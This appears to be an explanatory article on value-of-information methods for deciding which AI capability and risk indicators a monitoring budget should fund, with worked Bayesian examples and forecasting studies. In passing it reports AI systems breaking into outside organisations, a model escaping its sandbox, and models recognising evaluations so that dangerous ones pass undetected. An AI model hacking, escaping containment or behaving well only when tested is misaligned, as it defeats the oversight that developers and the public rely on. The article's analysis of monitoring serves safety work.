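# Value-of-information methods for allocating AI monitoring budgets

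## AI indicators, what they cost and which decisions they serve

Value-of-information methods are techniques from decision analysis and statistics for choosing which measurements to pay for. They value a measurement by how much it improves later decisions, so a measurement that would leave every choice unchanged has no value, however interesting it may be. Oil companies use these methods to decide whether to drill a test well, and health economists use them to decide whether another clinical trial is worthwhile. In AI monitoring, the buyer is a government institute, a developer's safety team, a foundation or a university group, and its fixed annual budget doesn't cover all the measurements it would like to make.

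An indicator is a repeatable measurement meant to inform a decision-maker about AI capability or risk, and a portfolio is the set of indicators that one budget pays for. The allocation problem is to choose the portfolio, which is harder than ranking indicators because the value of each depends on the others. For example, a test of hacking skill usually adds less if the buyer already has a good one.

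### Kinds of indicator

The simplest kind of indicator is the static benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. GPQA-Diamond, a standard example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and the score is the share that the AI system gets right. An agent benchmark gives the system a multi-step task and tools such as a browser or a command line. In SWE-bench Verified, the system has to repair a fault in real software, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works. An agent benchmark score measures the model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that handles tools, memory and retries.

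In a typical human study, researchers randomly assign novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without an AI system's help, and compare how far the two groups get. An expert survey needs only a panel of specialists, who estimate, say every six months, the probability that AI systems will do a certain job by a certain year. The specialists can all make the same mistake, but they can address questions that no test yet covers.

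An incident count tallies harmful or unauthorised events as they come to light, and the total depends heavily on the counting rule. A chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* has six entries between 21 July and 28 September 2026. Four cover AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breaking into outside organisations. One covers attempts on a Canadian government website, which the evaluator Transluce did not confidently attribute to OpenAI, and the last is a cancelled product launch. Anthropic and Google each disclosed three victims, so the same ten weeks yield a count of four disclosures, five with the Canadian attempts, or eight breached organisations. Google's three cases date from May but came out in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, so a count by date of disclosure depends partly on how actively journalists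 investigate.

### What a reading costs

Static benchmarks can cost almost nothing to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of a run by multiplying the amount of text a model processed by the price of that text. The median run on GPQA-Diamond cost eight cents among models that had at some point offered the best score for their price.

Agent benchmarks cost far more because the agent calls the model at every step of every task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks and recorded the cost of each run. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000 in total. The average evaluation cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests website navigation. Costs also varied widely with the choice of scaffold and model.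 On Online Mind2Web, one combination cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent across the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. The text counts eight benchmarks, but the cost table lists seven, whose medians add up to $790. Single runs cost as much as $2,829. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent prices, from June 2026, when one pass of a frontier model over one of five agent benchmarks cost between $64 and $2,270. SWE-bench Verified cost $715–935, compared with a median of $163 in Ndzomga's data, but this doesn't show a fivefold price rise, because the leaderboard uses a 50-task subset of the full 500-task benchmark.

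These figures cover model fees but not labour. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software. They also discarded a set of customer-service runs they had paid for, after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the test.

In studies with human participants, wages alone can exceed all of these costs. A hypothetical but unremarkable study that paid 100 volunteers $50 an hour for 20 hours each would spend $100,000 on wages, before recruitment and supervision. That is as much as the median bill for 125 agents on the leaderboard's benchmarks.

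### Why the bills have not fallen

As computing gets cheaper each year, a fixed monitoring budget might go further. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. The estimate is most certain for science and mathematics questions. For SWE-bench Verified, they had only 13 data points on the price-performance frontier, and their 90% interval ranges from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

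Benchmarking bills nevertheless held steady or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at much greater length before answering. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold. The cost of running a benchmark on the best-scoring model of the day grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

Organizations that monitor AI mostly miss out on the benefit of falling prices because they want to measure the newest systems. The full benefit goes to companies that need only last year's level of performance.

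Writing benchmark questions also costs money. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark as an asset that wears out. A question separates leading systems best when its difficulty is close to what they can do, so with each advance some questions stop being useful and have to be replaced with harder ones, which only scarce experts can write. In their model, the replacement cost rises ever more steeply as systems improve. A rising cost is plausible, but the steepness is an assumption, which they support with data from a hiring platform on the premium for expert evaluators.

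### Who pays

Foundations and universities paid for much of the public evidence above. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and free model access from OpenAI, whose models they rank. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. Governments fund evaluations through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or pass the cost to companies by law, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models.

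Developers have far more resources than a university group. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per employee per year, 100 employees would cost $20 million a year, 500 times the leaderboard's computing bill, although most of their work is not measurement.

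Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect too little spending overall. A private benchmark producer that captures a share α of a valid benchmark's total benefit invests until α times the total benefit of the next dollar equals one dollar. If α is one fifth, it stops when another dollar would still bring five dollars of total benefit.

### Decisions that a reading can change

Many people act on evaluation results, including customers choosing a product and investors choosing a company. For risk, the most important decisions are about precautions, the burdensome actions that an alarm can trigger. Developers took several such precautions in 2026.

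In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios described it as a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning runs intended for deployment (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September, OpenAI judged that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. It restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026).

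At the end of that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and later resumed it with the models cut off from the internet. On 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

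On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security or safety risk had prompted the six-week delay. One more indicator in October might well not have changed the decision to delay. But UA.News adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on security by January proved unsatisfactory, so measuring that progress could determine how long the delay lasts.

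More such decision points are coming. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation that requires risk assessments and testing. UA.News reports that his proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are also debating whether to keep some future models in-house, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

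OpenAI has named an indicator for one of these decisions. It proposes industry-wide capability limits, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses one. The limits would rest on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity may be a weak guide to the danger even if it weighs heavily in the decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the values the company has published.

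### From a reading to a probability

An indicator's reliability depends on how often it misses real danger and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that, before testing a new model, a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance (the prior) that it is dangerous in some specific way. The monitor can run a test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

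Picture 1,000 models like this one. A hundred are dangerous, and the test raises an alarm for 80 of them. Nine hundred are harmless, and the test raises an alarm for 90 of those. Of 170 alarms, 80 are right, so the posterior, the probability after the reading, is 47%:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

If the test raises no alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%. If it does raise one, the probability is still only 47%, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. Whether 47% justifies a pause depends on how much harm the pause and the danger would each do.

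Both error rates can change. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) than in GPT-6 Astra. A dangerous model that recognises the test and behaves well will go undetected. If this halved the sensitivity to 40%, the test would cost as much to run as before, but an alarm would mean a 31% chance of danger and no alarm would mean 6.9%, nearly three times the earlier figure.

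### Fund, duplicate or drop

The monitor can fund each candidate indicator, duplicate it by paying for a second measurement of the same thing, or drop it and spend the money elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues spent their $40,000 on breadth, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They duplicated little; Ndzomga notes that they ran each pairing of scaffold and model only once. They dropped one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else together. They ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

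Another buyer could reasonably have chosen differently. At $800 per agent run, $40,000 pays for one run each of fifty agents or two runs each of twenty-five, and which is better depends on more than price.

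## What information is worth to a decision

Whether fifty single runs are a better purchase than twenty-five double runs depends on what the buyer would do differently after seeing the scores. Decision analysts put a number on this. The value of information is the expected loss (the average loss, weighted by probability) under the best choice made without the reading, minus the expected loss when the choice may depend on the reading. If L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a when the true state is s, and x is the reading, then

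V = min over a of E[L(a, s)] − E over x of [ min over a of E[L(a, s) | x] ]

The term to the left of the minus sign is for a decision-maker who must pick one action to cover every possible reading, and the term to the right is for one who sees the reading before picking. The result is in the same units as the losses, such as dollars or lives. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) uses the same definition to value advice from AI systems.

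### Howard's clairvoyant

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the Bayesian treatment of such problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Five years later, Ronald Howard of Stanford University stated the idea briefly and in general form in "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information used only probabilities. Howard objected that if a person is as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, Shannon's measure gives both pieces of news the same weight.

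Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns for a fee. Knowing its own cost would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, but knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can bid just below it and be sure of the contract.

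Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that a joint value can also be smaller than the sum, so a buyer cannot find the value of a set of indicators by adding up their separate values.

The value of perfect information is the most a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown before the decision. No real study of the same unknown can be worth more. The value of sample information is the value of the imperfect evidence from a particular study, which depends on the study's size and error rates. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net value.

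### The safeguard example in full

The monitor in the previous section assigned a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 if no precaution is taken, and a precaution such as a delayed release prevents that loss completely but causes a loss of 20 itself.

Without a reading, the monitor can always take the precaution and lose 20, or never take it and lose 0.10 × 100 = 10 on average. The better choice is not to take it. Taking the precaution has the lower expected loss only when the probability of danger is above 20/100, or 20%.

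With perfect information, the monitor would take the precaution only for dangerous models. The expected loss would be 0.10 × 20 = 2, so perfect information is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

The actual test from the previous section raises an alarm for 17% of models. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 47%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the monitor takes the precaution and loses 20 instead of an expected 47. For the other 83% of models, the chance of danger is 2.4%, so the monitor goes ahead at an expected loss of 2.4.

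Expected loss with the indicator = 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4 ≈ 5.4

Value of the indicator = 10 − 5.4 = 4.6

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 models, 80 correct alarms each save 80 (the avoided loss of 100, less 20 for the precaution), for a total of 6,400. The 90 false alarms each waste 20, for a total of 1,800. The net gain is 4,600, or 4.6 per model.

If one unit is $100,000, the indicator is worth $460,000 per model. A version that cost $100,000 to run, the same as the wages in the previous section's hypothetical human study, would have a net value of $360,000. Any cost of delaying a harmless release to wait for the result would also have to be subtracted.

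The indicator's value depends heavily on its error rates. If dangerous models learned to recognise the test and its sensitivity halved to 40%, an alarm would still justify the precaution. But the indicator's value would fall by about 70%, from 4.6 to 1.4, because the losses from false alarms would not change.

### Readings that cannot change the choice

If the same action is best whatever the reading is, the two terms in the definition are equal and the reading is worth nothing, even if the indicator is good. The table uses the prior and error rates from the safeguard example and varies only the cost of the precaution.

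| Cost of the precaution | Best choice without a reading | Value of perfect information | Value of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take the precaution | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | Take the precaution | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Either | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | No precaution | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 50 | No precaution | 5.0 | 0 |

At a cost of 50, the monitor would go ahead even after an alarm, because a 47% chance of losing 100 is slightly better than a certain loss of 50. At a cost of 2, the monitor would take the precaution even without an alarm, because the remaining 2.4% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 2. The indicator is most valuable when the two actions are about equally good without it. A company that will release its model whatever the test finds is in the same position as the monitor in the bottom row, and a better test helps only if it is good enough to change the company's decision.

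Straub and colleagues make the same point about nuclear waste. Geologists assessed the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years at each of three candidate sites for an underground repository in Switzerland. The unknowns to study further are those more likely to change which site is best, even if others might move that probability more.

Even a valuable test can leave a decision unchanged. *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses a conservation problem in which managers can test a site for disease before moving frogs there. The test adds about 10 frogs to the expected population. It has a 60% chance of changing the plan, which adds about 17 frogs, and a 40% chance of leaving the plan as it was. The paper suggests reporting this 40% alongside the average, since some managers would rather avoid the risk of a wasted test.

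In the safeguard example, a reading has an 83% chance of not changing the decision. The indicator's entire value of 4.6 comes from the other 17% of cases, in which an alarm sounds and switching to the precaution saves 27 on average. A funder would be mistaken to drop the indicator because its first few readings changed no decisions, since that is normal even for an indicator that is worth its cost.

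### Why free information should not hurt

For an ideal decision-maker, even a poor test cannot be worse than no test, as long as it is free. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The proof needs several premises, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, set out in detail:

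- Looking costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The decision-maker has one precise probability for each state and always chooses the action with the best expected result.
- They update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation of the 47%, and know beforehand that they will.
- Looking does not affect the true state, or how well any action would turn out in that state.
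- Exactly one of the possible readings occurs, and the decision-maker learns which one.

Given these premises, someone who looks at the reading before acting can choose a separate action for each reading, instead of one action to cover them all. The action they would have chosen without looking is still available, so they do at least as well after every reading, and therefore on average. They do strictly better on average if there is some chance of a reading that makes a different action better.

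In the safeguard example, a policy of no precaution loses an average of 8 through dangerous models that would have set off the alarm and 2 through dangerous models that would not. Looking replaces the loss of 8 with a loss of 3.4 from taking the precaution after alarms, and leaves the loss of 2 unchanged. The guarantee covers only the average, so looking can still turn out worse than not looking, as it does in 90 of every 170 alarms.

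A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s extends the comparison to two imperfect indicators. If randomly scrambling some of indicator A's readings would reproduce indicator B, then A is worth at least as much as B in every decision. Otherwise, B is worth more in at least one decision. For example, suppose a second indicator raises alarms more readily than the safeguard indicator, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Neither is a scrambled version of the other, so which is worth more depends on the decision. When the precaution costs 20, the safeguard indicator is worth 4.6 and the second 2.2, but when the precaution costs 4, the safeguard indicator is worth 1.3 and the second 2.0.

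### Where the argument fails

Good's theorem assumes precise probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for new kinds of AI risk, where an honest estimate may be a range. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules for such beliefs.

A variant of the safeguard example shows how this can happen. The monitor is sure of the 10% prior but does not know how to interpret a new test, because a dangerous model might give itself away or might behave suspiciously well. The test is either the usual indicator or the same indicator with its readings swapped, and the monitor is unwilling to assign probabilities to these two interpretations. After any reading, the chance of danger is 2.4% under one interpretation and 47% under the other. A monitor who guards against the worst case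 will therefore take the precaution whatever the reading and lose 20, compared with an expected loss of 10 without the test. A monitor who gave each interpretation a 50% chance would stay at 10% and ignore the test.

The premise that looking leaves the true state unchanged can fail when other people react to whether you look. In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put money into one of two boxes, choosing the box and the amount based on whether she expected you to look out of the window to check the weather before you chose. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, choosing without looking is worth $1 and looking first is worth 50 cents, even though looking is free.

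The case is contrived, but reactions to monitoring are common. A developer who expects an outside institute to test a model might cut back on its own checks. With the indicator in place, the expected loss in the safeguard example is 2 + 34p, where p is the prior, and it reaches 10 when p is 23.5%. If the developer's reaction raised the prior from 10% to above that level, even a free test would be worse than none. Developers who expect a test may instead take more care, which would make the test worth more than 4.6.

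People can also misuse what they learn. Amin and colleagues study a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw partly on the same evidence. When the overlap is moderate and the AI system is weak, the advice makes the person's decisions worse. The bottom row of the table gives an example. After one alarm the chance of danger is 47%, and a monitor is right to go ahead without a precaution that costs 50. If a second report only restates the first test's data, a monitor who takes it for independent confirmation will calculate an 88% chance of danger and pay 50 to avoid an expected loss of 47. Over all models, the expected loss rises from 10 to 10.5. The value of information is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a reading will achieve in practice.

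Ahmed and Salow's counterexample concerns imprecise readings. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a viewer can only tell where the hand is to within one position. If it points to 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays $1 looks attractive, but it loses. At every position, the reading makes the wrong answer look more likely, so the viewer does better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of what the viewer learns, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the theorem is less obvious than it seems. They recommend making one's action depend on the answer to a question. A monitor can do this by committing beforehand to a rule, such as taking the precaution if and only if the alarm sounds, which is how the 4.6 was calculated.

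### How health economists set research priorities

Health economists have done the most to turn the theory into standard practice. Health services must use incomplete evidence to decide which treatments to pay for, and research funders must decide which gaps in that evidence are worth filling. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten et al., 2020), written for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, gives guidance on these decisions.

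The analyst begins with a model of costs and health effects and gives every uncertain quantity in it a probability distribution. Poorly understood quantities should get wide distributions, even when nobody has data on them, because giving a quantity no distribution treats it as known for certain. A computer then draws a value for each quantity, records how well every treatment does, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times.

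Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the next step with an invented example that has three treatments and five draws. They measure results in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health), after deducting the health that the same money could have bought elsewhere. The treatment with the best average scores 13, but in three of the five draws another treatment does better. Picking the best treatment in each draw would give an average of 15, so perfect information is worth 2 per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, that comes to 943 after discounting for time, or about $47 million at $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year.

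A research programme that costs more than $47 million is not worth funding, and the analysis can stop there. A cheaper programme may be worth funding, so the analyst next identifies which unknowns account for most of the value. Finally, the analyst estimates the value of sample information for specific study designs and chooses the design with the highest net value, after subtracting the study's cost and any harm to participants who receive the worse treatment while it runs.

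Much of the $47 million comes from assuming that the decision will stay relevant for five years. With a one-year horizon, the value would be $10 million. Fenwick and colleagues say that published studies often use horizons of 10 to 20 years without clear justification, and they recommend testing several. Analyses of AI monitors should probably use much shorter horizons, since a new model can replace the one being tested within months.

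The method also helps when a decision has options between yes and no. For example, a health service can pay for a promising treatment only for patients in a study, which produces evidence and limits the harm if the treatment turns out badly. OpenAI's decision to give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra is similar, provided that someone collects and uses what the testers find.

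Funders in the UK and the US have run pilot projects with these methods, but Fenwick and colleagues report that their use in real decisions remains limited. They attribute this partly to a shortage of people with the skills, and partly to a perception that the analysis is complex, slow to compute, hard to interpret and omits some important uncertainties.

### When the analysis is not worth its cost

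A value-of-information analysis also costs money, and sometimes the information it provides is not worth the cost. Howard and Matheson's collection includes a paper by Matheson on this subject, "The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation". Computing can be expensive. The traditional way to value information about a single quantity runs one simulation inside another, so 10,000 draws in each require 100 million runs of the model, although faster methods exist. But Howard and Matheson say that most of the effort in a real decision analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results, and cheaper computing does little to reduce that effort.

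The definition of value also applies to the analysis itself. Suppose an indicator costs $100,000, and the monitor thinks there is a 90% chance that it is worth $460,000 and a 10% chance that it is worth nothing because nobody would act on an alarm. Buying it without analysis has an expected net value of $314,000. A perfect analysis would improve on that only by avoiding the 10% chance of wasting $100,000, so it is worth at most $10,000. At the previous section's assumed staff cost of $200,000 a year, that pays for about two and a half weeks of one person's time. If the indicator cost $400,000 instead, the expected net value of buying it would be only $14,000, and the same analysis would be worth up to $40,000.

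A rough calculation is often enough. In the safeguard example, the value of perfect information follows from the prior and the two costs, and it rules out any indicator priced above 8 without an estimate of error rates. Where more work is justified, it may be better to spend more of it on estimating the prior than on the test's exact sensitivity. The indicator is worth 1.3 with a prior of 5% and 11.2 with a prior of 20%. With a prior below about 3%, it is worth nothing, because even an alarm would not justify the precaution.

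## Information as a change of belief

The value of 4.6 in the safeguard example depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. An institute that publishes its measurements for anyone to use often knows neither, because it doesn't know who will read them or what those readers might do. Forecasting researchers therefore also use "value of information" to mean how much a person expects an answer to change their forecast, which doesn't involve a decision.

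### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a person is about a question. If p is their probability that the answer is yes, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has none. The 10% prior in the safeguard example has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new forecast q has moved from an old forecast p:

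D(q ‖ p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence between the old forecast p and the new forecast q is zero if the forecast has not changed. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the divergence is the improvement in score they expect from replacing p with q, if q is right.

In the safeguard example, an alarm moves the forecast from 10% to 47%, a divergence of 0.646 bits. No alarm moves it to 2.4%, a divergence of 0.065 bits. Weighting these divergences by the probabilities of an alarm (17%) and no alarm (83%) gives 0.163 bits, which is also the average fall in entropy, from 0.469 to 0.306 bits. The indicator therefore removes about 35% of the monitor's uncertainty on average.

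The two calculations agree only on average. An alarm changes the belief a lot but leaves it less certain than before, because 47% is close to even odds and the entropy rises to almost 1 bit.

### A score for forecasting questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies how to make forecasts useful, has applied this measure to questions about AI. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, start with an "ultimate question" U, a distant outcome that matters in itself, and a "crux" c, a nearer event that might shed light on it. The score of the crux is its expected divergence:

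VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

An event that would change a forecast enormously still scores low if it is very unlikely to happen.

Raw scores are hard to compare between forecasters because a confident forecaster has little uncertainty to remove. A forecaster who gives U a one-in-a-million chance can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever raising that to 0.1%, since possible future forecasts must average to the present one. The institute therefore divides the score by H(P(U)), the score for learning the answer to U itself. The result, called the "percentage of maximum", is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that they expect the crux to remove.

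One respondent, for example, gave AI-caused extinction a probability of 0.1% and a certain warning event a probability of 0.5%, and would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if the event occurred. Half of the 0.1% therefore comes from cases where the event occurs, and the forecast would drop to 0.05% if it did not. The expected divergence is 0.0029 bits, or 25% of the maximum possible, which is the prior's entropy of 0.0114 bits. For someone with a prior of 17%, a crux that supplied the same 0.0029 bits would score only 0.4%.

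### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues investigated whether interviews with experts could produce better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-term forecasts). The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

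In an interview lasting about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it substantially, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The resulting chain of events and updated probabilities is a conditional tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions and promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the best questions.

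Eight superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, rated each question after about a minute's thought. The researchers used these ratings and other criteria to choose a shortlist, then asked the same people to spend about 20 minutes on each question on it. In all, they compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

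Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum, including ratings from a separate group of 11 experts who were worried about AI risk.

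| Event | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
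| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about harm from AI than the platform did (20% against 7%) and a smaller share about capabilities and investment (36% against 48%). McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mainly track capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals as guides to existential risk. They call the evidence for this weak, and the question with the superforecasters' third-highest score was about AI revenue.

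### How much weight the scores can bear

Selection partly explains the ninefold difference. The researchers picked most of the interview questions because they seemed promising and the platform questions because they were popular, and the same people did both the quick ratings and the final ones. The study therefore supports the whole procedure of interviewing and filtering, but it doesn't show that a typical expert's suggestion is nine times as informative as a popular question.

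The 3.55% score depends heavily on the respondent described above. Without that person's 25%, the average for the question would be about 0.5%. The 6.34% score also depends heavily on one strong opinion, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The ranking at the top of the table is therefore less reliable than the overall finding that the interview questions are more informative than the platform questions. For questions due by 2030, the simple averages are 1.22% for the interview set and 0.12% for the platform set. Removing the 25% answer would lower the interview average to about 0.78%, which is still more than six times the platform average.

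Ratings were also unstable. In the quick round, every respondent gave the deep-learning revenue question a score of zero, yet it came second in the main survey. By the time seven of the superforecasters considered combinations of four leading questions, their average probability of extinction had risen to 0.94%, mainly because two of them had roughly quadrupled their forecasts.

The scores also depend on whose beliefs they describe. The experts, whose average extinction forecast was 17%, ranked the absence of an aligned AI system first and the feasibility of pathogens near the bottom, whereas the superforecasters found the pathogen question more informative. For the experts, questions due by 2030 had an average score of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for later ones. A monitor who shares their views would therefore have to wait decades for the most informative answers.

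A more basic problem is that nobody knows how well people forecast extinction, or how well they forecast one event on the assumption that another has happened. Many respondents at first gave contradictory answers, assigning a higher probability to extinction and the crux together than to extinction alone. The method also takes a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a shorter version for most uses.

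A real test must wait until 2030, when the earliest of the 13 interview questions are due. The researchers propose asking the participants for new forecasts then, to see whether they change their minds as much as they expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions. The one about power-seeking asks whether developers will have to try to disable or destroy a system worth over $5 million after behaviour such as hacking. The AI break-ins of 2026 resemble this scenario, but OpenAI paused training and cancelled a launch, which may not count as trying to disable or destroy a system, so the question's wording may leave it open despite the break-ins.

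There is some reason to doubt the probabilities behind the scores. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters in an earlier tournament had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that occurred. The eight raters had taken part in that tournament, and if they also underestimated how likely the cruxes were, their scores gave some cruxes the wrong weight.

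### Value of discrimination

People who disagree about a risk may want an indicator that would bring them closer together. The institute's "value of discrimination" measures how far a question is expected to do so. If G is the gap between two people's forecasts of U, calculated from the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions because either person could be right, then

VOD = G(now) − [P(c) × G(if c) + P(not c) × G(if not c)]

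If the two people disagree about P(c), the calculation uses a compromise probability based on the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its value is positive and a divergent crux if its value is negative, in which case the two should expect its answer to increase their disagreement.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used this measure in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics exchanged arguments in writing and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100.

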